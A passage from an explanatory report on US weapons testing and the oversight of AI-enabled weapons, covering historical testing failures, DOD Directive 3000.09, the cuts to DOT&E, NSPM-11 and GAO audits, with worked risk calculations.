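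Feaver's model predicts that a service will test a weapon carefully when its failure would kill the service's own people. The torpedo and Bradley cases weaken that prediction. Submariners and infantrymen bore the risk, but other people in their services decided how to test. People who don't face a risk themselves may give it little weight when they plan tests.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Civilians sometimes impose a safety feature that officers fear will make a weapon less dependable. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver calls the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to detonate by accident or without authority. These aims conflict because a device that blocks unauthorised use can also block authorised use. If a jammed lock or missing code blocked one in every 200 authorised uses, about five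 of a force's 1,000 weapons would fail in a war.

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces across Europe. Late that year, members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases and were alarmed to find armed allied aircraft with little more than an American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who travelled with them, discussed the idea of a coded lock with engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO commands. Some officers worried that the locks would reduce readiness, and the navy kept them off its missile submarines for decades because a submarine might be out of contact when it needed the code.

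Kennedy set the standard and laboratories outside the armed services developed the device, so he could weigh the officers' objections against the advice of engineers who did not work for them. Civilians had less control over how the services used the codes. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, later wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the Minuteman launch codes to a row of zeros so that they could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the missiles had the locks civilians wanted, but the codes were not secret enough to prevent an unauthorized launch.

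The truck model presents a similar dilemma. If officials raise the confidence threshold for marking a vehicle as military, the model will mislabel fewer civilian trucks but miss more military ones.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system that can identify and engage targets largely automatically. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on its way back to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The next day the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting the aircraft. On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

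The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and little contact with other units, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The training was at fault as well as the software, because the crew could have caught the error only by doubting the system's classification.

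A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the means of telling friend from foe had performed poorly in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem properly. Unlike Newport, the army had accurate results, but no official with the power to restrict the system acted on them.

The task force also pointed to the scale of the operation, which involved about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If every sortie came within view of every unit, there would be roughly 2.5 million encounters, and an error rate of one in a million would lead to two or three attacks on friendly aircraft. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating a rate that low would take 3 million trials without an error. No test range could run that many, so safety depended on the operators. The task force recommended giving them more oversight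 and control of the system.

### What an independent tester needs

*Test and Evaluation* (GAO, 1997) examined DOT&E's influence on 13 weapon programmes and found that the office usually pressed for more testing, under more realistic conditions, than the services proposed. The Air Force saw no need to try a large parachute drop from its C-17 transport before full production. DOT&E insisted, and the tests showed that turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could collapse parachutes. DOT&E also made soldiers carry the Javelin anti-tank missile a realistic distance before firing it. Some missiles then failed to leave their tubes, and the Army redesigned a faulty part.

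GAO had already defended DOT&E before Congress, and 13 case studies cannot show what the services would have found on their own. But the faults were real, and in several cases the service had argued against the test that found them.

Testers need continuing power to check repairs, as well as independence from the developer. In 1939, after Newport reported unexplained early explosions, the bureau's chief arranged for a physicist to investigate. In about a week, the physicist and his assistants found four causes and reported that the station's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The chief ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. The physicist had the expertise to investigate and had access for that week, but he had no continuing power to check the repairs.

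Access can also depend on who extracts the data. When the Air Force tested a new radar for its AWACS surveillance aircraft, DOT&E insisted that service personnel learn to operate the contractor's data-extraction system, so that the contractor no longer handled the results. If a ministry can read an AI model's test logs only with the supplier's software and staff, the supplier still handles the results.

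Testers need protection as well. Staff in the services' own test agencies told GAO that they could voice unpopular findings more easily when DOT&E backed them. DOT&E's director also has some protection, because the U.S. Code requires a president who removes the director to give Congress the reasons. These protections don't guarantee that a bad test result will stop production. The Pentagon approved full production of the M1A2 tank after DOT&E found it unsuitable, and of the Joint STARS surveillance aircraft after it met only 18 of 71 performance criteria.

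### Does independent testing take too long?

Armed services have long complained that outside testers delay their programs and add expense. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that DOT&E was hindering acquisition reform, and in 1995 a House committee recommended repealing its charter. POGO's *Independent weapons testing comes under fire again* dismisses the claim of large delays as "specious", but POGO is a watchdog group that campaigns for independent testing. GAO provides better evidence. When it reviewed DOT&E's oversight again in 2015, it found few significant disputes and limited cost increases and delays.

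The first armour tests in the Pentagon's joint live-fire programme began almost two years late, mainly because officials and testers could not agree on objectives and methods. Planning for the programme's aircraft tests went ahead without major conflict, which suggests that the disagreement caused the delay, rather than the testing itself. GAO also found that live-fire tests made up a very small percentage of the weapons programmes' costs.

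Skipping tests did not reliably save time either. The army expected to field the Sergeant York in six and a half years, but was forecasting ten by the time the gun was cancelled. That was still faster than the 12-year average for seven other major army systems, but the programme never produced a usable weapon. GAO could not separate the effects of the rushed schedule from those of the gun's technical difficulties.

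Delaying a weapon to test it can still be the wrong choice. Suppose a test takes three months, and a serious fault missed before fielding would leave the force with a bad weapon for 21 months, as happened with the Mark 14. If a month of waiting does as much harm as a month with the bad weapon, the test is worthwhile when its chance of revealing such a fault is above 3/21, or one in seven. A force with no other weapon loses more by waiting, so it would need a better chance than that. The argument for delay is strongest when the force has an adequate older weapon.

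### Weapons that change every week

AI testers can repeat Newport's mistake with the depth recorder. If a team labels its training images and its test images by the same mistaken rule, the model will learn the error, and its wrong answers will be scored as correct. A model can also meet every requirement in its contract and still fail in the field, as the Sergeant York did.

Untested updates are not new either. The Mark 14 torpedo's heavier warhead changed the depth at which it ran, and its higher speed made the earlier repair to the firing pin ineffective. By 1987 Congress had recognised the general problem and extended the live-fire law to upgrades that the defence secretary judged likely to affect a system's survivability or lethality significantly. That rule works if someone can tell in advance which changes matter, which is much harder with a retrained neural network.

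AI models can also change faster than earlier weapons did. The army made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin after its first operational test in 1993, and DOT&E insisted on another test before full production in 1997. That was about one change a month. A model updated weekly would go through about 200 versions in the same four years.

The American laws of the 1980s also depended on how weapons were manufactured. They required tests before full-rate production, when most of the weapons had not been built and most of the money had not been spent. Weinberger could cancel the Sergeant York when about a tenth of the guns had been delivered. Software has no comparable stage, since a new version can reach every unit on the day it is finished. Software is also easier to withdraw. When zinc plating clogged the navy's Mark 15 torpedoes, the bureau had to recall, strip and replate them, whereas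 a unit that has kept the previous version of a model can go back to it within minutes.

To keep up with weekly versions, testers would have to work alongside the developers and automate many checks. GAO warned in 1997 that DOT&E's participation in programme teams, and the merging of developmental with operational tests, could threaten its independence. A partial remedy is to have an outside office control the secret test data and the pass mark while programme staff run the checks on each new version.

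## Who must approve an AI weapon in the United States?

American law requires operational tests before a major weapon goes into full production. For a weapon that chooses its own targets, Pentagon policy also requires senior officials to give approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the rules for that review. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, approved the current text in January 2023 to replace a version from 2012.

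The new text was clearer but not much stricter. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and pointed out that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

### How much human judgement is enough?

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, though they need not control it manually. What counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the setting, according to a 2018 government paper quoted in the primer. On that reading, a commander's decision to release a munition might involve enough human judgement over empty desert where only enemy tanks are moving,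 but not beside a town.

The directive lays out who may approve weapons that choose their targets without an operator, and it does not require a human operator to always be in the loop. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the forces use autonomous capabilities.

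The directive also does not set an error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The under secretary for research and engineering, a civilian, oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Officials therefore decide later whether a munition must complete 300 trials without a failure, or 3,000.

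### Tests for every weapon

The directive's testing rules cover both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. They apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes, and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. Testers must check the hardware and software, run realistic developmental and operational tests, and look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon has to work against an enemy who adapts. It should also finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it should break off or request an operator's input.

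Separate rules cover updates made after a weapon's first operational test. DOT&E can direct further tests of each new "operating state", and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a whole new operational test. Suppose an update lets a munition go straight from searching to attacking, skipping the tracking state in which an operator could call it off. DOT&E could order a full retest because the update changes how the munition moves between states, even though it adds no new ones. These rules are less likely to catch problems with a retrained neural network, which may mistake one kind of vehicle for another even if the states and the paths between them stay the same. In that case, the directive requires only "appropriate" testing to ensure that the weapon's critical safety features still work.

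The civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force are responsible for the tests, which their services' test agencies largely carry out. DOT&E oversees the standards for operational tests and approves the test plans for major programmes and any others on its oversight list. For a small programme not on the list, the service in effect both plans and runs the test. The directive also requires monitoring after fielding, but it does not assign anyone to investigate an unintended engagement.

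### Three signatures, twice

| Official | Status | Approves before development | Approves before fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Civilian | Yes | Yes |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Civilian | Yes | No |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Civilian | No | Yes |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Military | Yes | Yes |

All three officials at each stage must agree, so the two civilians cannot outvote the vice chairman, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. The civilians are not necessarily more cautious than the vice chairman. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wants the department to adopt AI rapidly.

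Before development, the officials mostly examine plans. They check that the design allows for human judgement, that a test plan exists and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand it and switch it off, that someone will monitor it for changes in data and use, and that the legal review is complete. Formal development starts fairly late (in most smaller programmes, after the preliminary design review), so a service can build and fly early prototypes before the officials give their first approval.

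DOT&E does not sign approvals but has a seat on the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which advises the officials who do. The other seats belong to the three under secretaries, the general counsel, CDAO and the Joint Staff. Only government employees and serving personnel can be members, so suppliers cannot join. Breaking Defense described the group as a "central clearinghouse" that would help weapon developers through the approval process. When a service asks, the group advises it on whether a weapon needs the senior review and what problems might come up in that review.

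Three signatures give less protection than one might expect if all three officials read the same file. Suppose each has an even chance of spotting a serious fault that the test record reveals. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5³, or one in eight. But suppose there is also a 40% chance that the record doesn't reveal the fault at all, perhaps because nobody ran the desert trials. The weapon then gets through about 48% of the time:

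0.4 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.475

Adding a fourth official would reduce that only to about 44%, but ensuring the trials took place would bring it back to one in eight.

### Which weapons skip the review?

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. The directive also exempts two kinds of defensive weapon that attack equipment under an operator's supervision. One kind protects bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. The other protects deployed drones and other uncrewed craft. The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include some electronic attacks.

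Defences of this kind were in service long before the directive, and a crew under missile attack has little time to choose targets. But exempt defences can still be dangerous. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify, and Patriots destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003.

The service or agency that owns a weapon submits it for review, so it is the first to judge whether the weapon is exempt. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the department's purchasing guidance requires programmes to document that judgement. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. Someone must also judge whether a change is that large.

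Outsiders can't check how officials have drawn these lines. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson refused to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### The waiver

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The deputy secretary, a single civilian, can then remove the need for the three signatures. The directive does not define "urgent military need" or put a time limit on the waiver.

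The waiver covers only the review and its checklist. Other parts of the directive still require a service to complete the tests and the legal review, but in practice the three officials also confirm that it has done so. If DOT&E does not oversee the weapon, a waiver removes the main outside check that the tests took place.

### What is law and what is policy?

The senior review is Pentagon policy rather than law, so the defence secretary could abolish it without Congress's permission. But the law does require the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The secretary must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement to tell Congress about waivers.

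DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983, has a firmer legal basis. Under the U.S. Code, its director is a civilian whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, has access to the department's test records, and must report to Congress. For a major programme, DOT&E must approve the operational test plan and report on the results before full-rate production. A secretary can't cancel these duties by memo. DOT&E can inspect and report but can't veto a programme, and the department can go ahead after a bad report, as it did with the M1A2 tank. Cost largely determines which programmes count as major, so these requirements may not cover a cheap munition unless DOT&E adds it to the oversight list. DOT&E's authority over which updates to an autonomous weapon need new tests comes from the directive, which the secretary can rewrite.

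The services' own test agencies and CDAO depend more on departmental rules than on statute. A 2021 departmental memo set out CDAO's role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, although Congress has also given it some duties. Under the directive, CDAO issues guidance on testing the AI in weapons and advises the secretary. It also runs the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan, and the officials in the senior review must verify that an AI weapon is consistent with that plan. GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, and that CDAO had filled only three of the ten posts in its responsible-AI division that February, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

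Pentagon policy requires legal review, and the review applies binding law. The directive orders the military departments to review the legality of buying or modifying any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates on those that go to senior review. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that obliges its members to review new weapons. A secretary could therefore change the procedure, but could not exempt the forces from the law of war, which forbids indiscriminate weapons whether or not a lawyer has reviewed them. Congress has added legal reviews to the law on annual reporting, according to the summary in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation.

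### The overdue update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. By early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published any changes to the review, exemptions and waiver of 2023. It may have issued an update without releasing it, since the law requires it to notify Congress but not the public.

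A revision would have to deal with at least one new body, the Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon is setting it up and wants Congress to give it "service-like authorities", including powers to buy equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review. It treats the other combatant commands mainly as users and does not settle who would submit a weapon that the new command had developed for itself.

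### A munition that hunts tanks

Suppose the army develops a loitering munition that circles over an area and attacks any vehicle that its model identifies as a tank. The munition is autonomous under the directive because nobody picks the particular tank. Telling it to attack "tanks" does not count as selecting a target, because a specific target group must be a discrete one, such as a particular formation, rather than a type of vehicle. No exemption covers a lethal weapon that goes out to attack. The army therefore needs three signatures before formal development, then the tests and the legal review, and three more signatures before fielding. If the army later wants the munition to attack trucks as well, it will probably need another review because the target set has changed.

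The army could avoid the review by changing the procedure and leaving the munition mostly unchanged. If an operator has to select each tank before the attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous. Just Security describes a real case that looks similar. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack mission, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. The exemption depends on a weapon's intended use, so an autonomous capability that the service says it won't use might not trigger the review.

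The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval, so they cannot turn on such a capability later on their own authority. But if they obtain a waiver during a war, their forces may rely on a mode that testers had little reason to try.

An operator's selection can also go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, 20 minutes after reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

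### Software that ranks targets

Suppose the army buys software that combines drone video with other intelligence and gives officers a ranked list of targets to approve. The software can reach units without the three signatures, whether or not the army classes it as part of a weapon. If the army decides it is not part of a weapon system, the directive does not cover it, so neither the senior review nor the directive's testing rules apply. If the army treats it as part of a weapon, it counts as a semi-autonomous system, because that category includes functions such as cueing potential targets to operators, as long as an operator keeps the decision. It must then go through the tests and the legal review, but not the senior review.

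The main reason to leave the software out is that a person approves every strike. How much safety that adds depends on how many mistakes the person catches. Suppose a force launches 100 of the tank-hunting munitions, which needed six approvals, and 5% attack the wrong vehicle. That makes five wrong strikes. Over the same period, the software proposes 1,000 targets, and 5% of those, or 50, are wrong. Officers would have to reject 45 of the 50, or 90%, to get down to five wrong strikes. If they catch 60%, the software contributes to 20 wrong strikes, four times as many as the munitions.

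Numbers on that scale are realistic. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers may have approved many of the targets beforehand, and the figure doesn't show how much the software influenced each choice. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough for control when AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

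Target-ranking software faces other checks. The Pentagon has separate guidance on testing AI, and DOT&E can oversee a software programme. Maven became a formal programme in March 2026, which gives it a more settled place in the department's budget and purchasing system. These arrangements can show whether the software works, but none requires the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman to decide in advance whether the forces should rely on it to choose targets.

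In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked how the coming update to the directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations as well as by autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026). In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a wider definition of an autonomous weapon. It would include software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if the software only commands the drones that fire.

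Their definition would cover software that runs a whole attack but not the ranked list, because an officer's approval counts as human intervention. They also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the ranked list but might also include route planners and programs that sort intelligence reports, and a handful of senior officials could not review them all. A narrower rule might require senior officials to review software only once its recommendations are used in more than a set number of strikes a day, or once officers have less than a set time to check each recommendation.

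## Who can waive or shrink the American checks?

The Pentagon's test rules work only if officials keep them in force and employ enough people to apply them. Since May 2025, its civilian leaders have cut the staff of DOT&E, the independent operational testing office, and moved CDAO, the AI office, down a level in the department. They have also created a board that can waive requirements Congress has not written into law. These changes are consistent with civilian control because the president's appointees are deciding how closely to monitor the armed forces. The appointees have mostly chosen to reduce monitoring.

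### Fewer testers

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also gave officials seven days to end contractor support and put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge. Hegseth cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and expected to save more than $300 million a year. DOT&E kept its statutory duties but had far fewer people to perform them.

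DOT&E had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But a GAO table adds up to 89, perhaps because it leaves out two directorates that the Pentagon abolished, one of which handled emerging technologies. Both counts fall to 30 after the order, and GAO's rises to 45 by January 2026.

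DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes. Its oversight list stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for four years, then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its attention. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from two or three, depending on which staff count is right, to nearly four. Some staff told GAO they now covered kinds of warfare they did not know well.

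The order also had less visible drawbacks. In August 2026 members of both armed services committees wrote to Hegseth demanding that he reverse it. Their letter, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), draws on GAO's findings to describe how staff lost access for about two months to the central database of test results, which is managed by a contractor, the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses. DOT&E also lost its senior civilian deputies, whose rank was roughly equivalent to a two-star general's. A more junior official may find it harder to tell a general that a test was inadequate.

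The gap is widest in the Pentagon's "middle tier" purchasing route, which fields equipment quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on that route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. DOT&E staff warned GAO that the services could use the route to avoid legally required tests. A service that bought an autonomous drone this way would largely oversee its own testing.

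GAO concluded that the cuts to the testing office raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Military Times points out that GAO did not identify a case where this had happened. That is only mildly reassuring, since a smaller office is also less likely to document the shortfalls.

Outsiders also have less information about testing now. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the letter. The members of Congress argue that the law entitles the public to those reports, but the passage they quote requires only that an unclassified version go to Congress.

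### An AI office with a new superior

In August 2025 the Pentagon had CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. Some analysts feared that the change would sideline its work. Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had instead allowed the office "to move much more quickly".

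Both views could be right, because CDAO promotes AI and also oversees its responsible use. A CDAO official who thought a model was unsafe used to be one step from the deputy secretary, who could settle disputes between offices. Now that official must first persuade the under secretary, Emil Michael, who advocates rapid adoption and also has a say in approving autonomous weapons.

The argument for combining these jobs is that an under secretary responsible for both adoption and safety can order a repair without negotiating with another part of the department, and everybody knows whom to blame if the system fails. But he has a reason to accept weak evidence when a project he has promoted is running late. DOT&E is outside his chain of command, so the cuts there weakened one of the few offices that could contradict him.

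### The Barrier Removal Board

Michael gained another power on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth issued the department's AI strategy. In it the Department of War (2026) tells the under secretary to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any non-statutory requirement. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to be eliminated, along with obstacles to data sharing, security authorisations, contracting and hiring. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks".

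The board cannot waive the law of war, the live-fire tests that Congress requires for major systems, or DOT&E's duty to approve a major programme's operational test plan. But most of the rules written specifically for AI are policy, including the checks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan and the rule that operational testers keep a secret set of test data. On its face, the board's authority allows it to waive both.

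It is less clear whether the board could waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 reserves that waiver for the deputy secretary and limits it to urgent military need, but the strategy gives the board a general waiver power without that limit. Hegseth set no criteria for the board's waivers and did not require it to record its reasons or consult DOT&E. The board may still do so, but the strategy leaves that to the under secretary.

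The strategy also requires CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the newest AI models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release, and the department is to treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. Suppose that security approval and installation take 20 of the 30 days, and that operators can complete 20 realistic trials a day. The remaining ten days allow 200 trials. If none fails, they support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or five months. Automated tests run much faster, but they can't show how a tired operator responds to a wrong answer. Officials may still hold a model back, but if they treat the 30 days as a limit, they will have only the evidence they can gather in that time.

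The strategy's incentives also favour speed. CDAO must track each project's deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, and rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and impact. A model that fails badly should eventually score poorly on mission impact, but Hegseth did not ask for a separate measure of errors or harm to civilians. In Feaver's model of when a service skips a test, this funding rule raises *b*, the benefit of skipping, because a project that spends another month on trials has less usage to report when officials allocate money.

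### What did the president assign?

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, endorses faster adoption but also contains a broad duty of assurance. It replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance that went with it. Four of its provisions bear most directly on testing:

| Section | Task | Who must do it | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(c) | Ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test it rigorously | The whole "national security enterprise" | No date |
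| 3(c) | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September 2026 |
| 5(e) | Develop a strategy for AI risk management and assurance | The defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | 3 October 2026 |
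| 5(f) | Submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | The defence secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |

In the memorandum, the White House named the officials who must write the test methods and gave them 120 days. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director must review those methods before publication. The memorandum also calls for a plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The objection that no office is responsible for assurance is therefore too strong as a description of sections 3 and 5.

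The objection is much stronger against section 2. The "national security enterprise" consists of the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role, so the duty to ensure that AI works falls on all of them together. Section 2(d) does make commanders and agency heads accountable, but for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. A commander could meet all of these obligations while using a model that often mistakes civilian trucks for military ones.

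The public text names no official to set the acceptable error rate for a system, check that an agency has used the standard test methods, or stop a system that fails. The two White House officials review the methods but not the results. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include detecting, analysing and recovering from malfunctions, but the phrase appears nowhere outside the definitions, so it assigns the task to no one. The classified annex or the governance policy could fill these gaps.

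A president might reasonably leave them open. The memorandum preserves agencies' existing legal authority, so the defence secretary can still stop a system or order an investigation. Agencies also use AI for very different purposes, and a central office might know too little about a submarine or a satellite to judge a test. But this reasoning depends on the agencies having working testing offices of their own. Trump mentioned neither DOT&E nor CDAO in the public text, and he routed the Pentagon's share of the test methods through the NSA, whose expertise is in intercepting communications and securing computer systems. The NSA is well placed to test whether an enemy can tamper with a model, but testing whether a model can tell a pickup truck from a rocket launcher through dust requires other skills.

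The memorandum requires the test methods to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the officials met the October deadline.

### Ten AI projects under audit

Congress had already asked GAO to examine how the Pentagon was carrying out its policy on responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO published its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. Auditors reviewed policies, interviewed officials and surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

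Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. But when asked about particular systems, four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding.

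These figures describe ten projects out of at least 378, and GAO warns against generalising from them. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12% to 74% of the department's projects. The respondents were also describing their own work. They answered in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy, so the survey cannot measure the strategy's effects.

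GAO's findings about CDAO rest on firmer evidence, because they come from CDAO's own officials and records. A 2023 memo authorised the ten responsible-AI posts, including one for an ethicist, but officials thought they were unlikely to fill the seven vacancies while CDAO was restructuring after its move. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council through which the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Air Force was building its own oversight structure and struggled to learn what others were doing. The council now meets again but has no charter, so it could stop meeting again.

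Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible-AI tools did not work on classified networks, where it would presumably do much of its targeting. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. More staff at CDAO might fix the Marines' problem, but the Air Force's problem depends partly on what its contracts require suppliers to disclose.

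GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier AI recommendations that the department had left open. The Pentagon agreed to the two new recommendations by email but gave no completion date. As EconoTimes notes, GAO will update their status only after confirming what the department has done.

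### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that delay is also dangerous. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. Soldiers who wait a year for software that detects incoming drones must use something worse in the meantime, and any deaths the delay causes will not appear in a test report. Officials are more likely to lose their jobs for approving a bad system than for holding up a good one, so a bureaucracy left to itself will probably be too cautious.

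AI makes the problem worse because models go out of date quickly. If a rival fields each new generation within a month and the United States takes a year, American forces will always be fighting with last year's models. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which names China first among America's adversaries, criticizes the "lagging pace" of buying innovative technology and the slowness in applying lessons from modern battlefields. The committee's support for moving faster matters because it is supposed to help restrain the Pentagon. The strategy adds that operators can give feedback on real use within days, and no test range reproduces a war.

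A calculation shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose a force uses software to label 1,000 vehicles a month. Its current software makes 50 mistakes, and a new model makes 20 if it is sound. But the new model may have a hidden fault that causes 100 mistakes a month, and without a test the force would take six months to notice. Let *q* be the chance of that fault. Waiting three months for a test that would reveal it costs 90 extra mistakes if the model is sound, and prevents 300 if it isn't. Waiting is better only if

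300*q* > 90(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must exceed about 23%. For many routine updates the risk will be lower than that, and the force would do better to field the new model straight away.

Shortening the test to one month changes the result. The test then leads to only 30 extra mistakes when the model is sound, so it is worthwhile once *q* exceeds about 9%. Faster testing therefore provides much of the benefit Hegseth wants while keeping the protection, but it requires more testers, who must be ready earlier and have better access to data.

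GAO's December 2025 review of the department's test policies supports both halves of that conclusion. GAO agreed with the reformers that the policies did not suit rapid development, and it recommended practices such as involving testers early. By August 2026 the Pentagon had carried out none of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to Senator Warren's office. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former defence officials accepted that cutting DOT&E could speed up fielding but warned that it might remove critical independent oversight. How much time the cuts save is uncertain, because GAO had found limited delays in 2015. As of May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress an analysis justifying the cuts.

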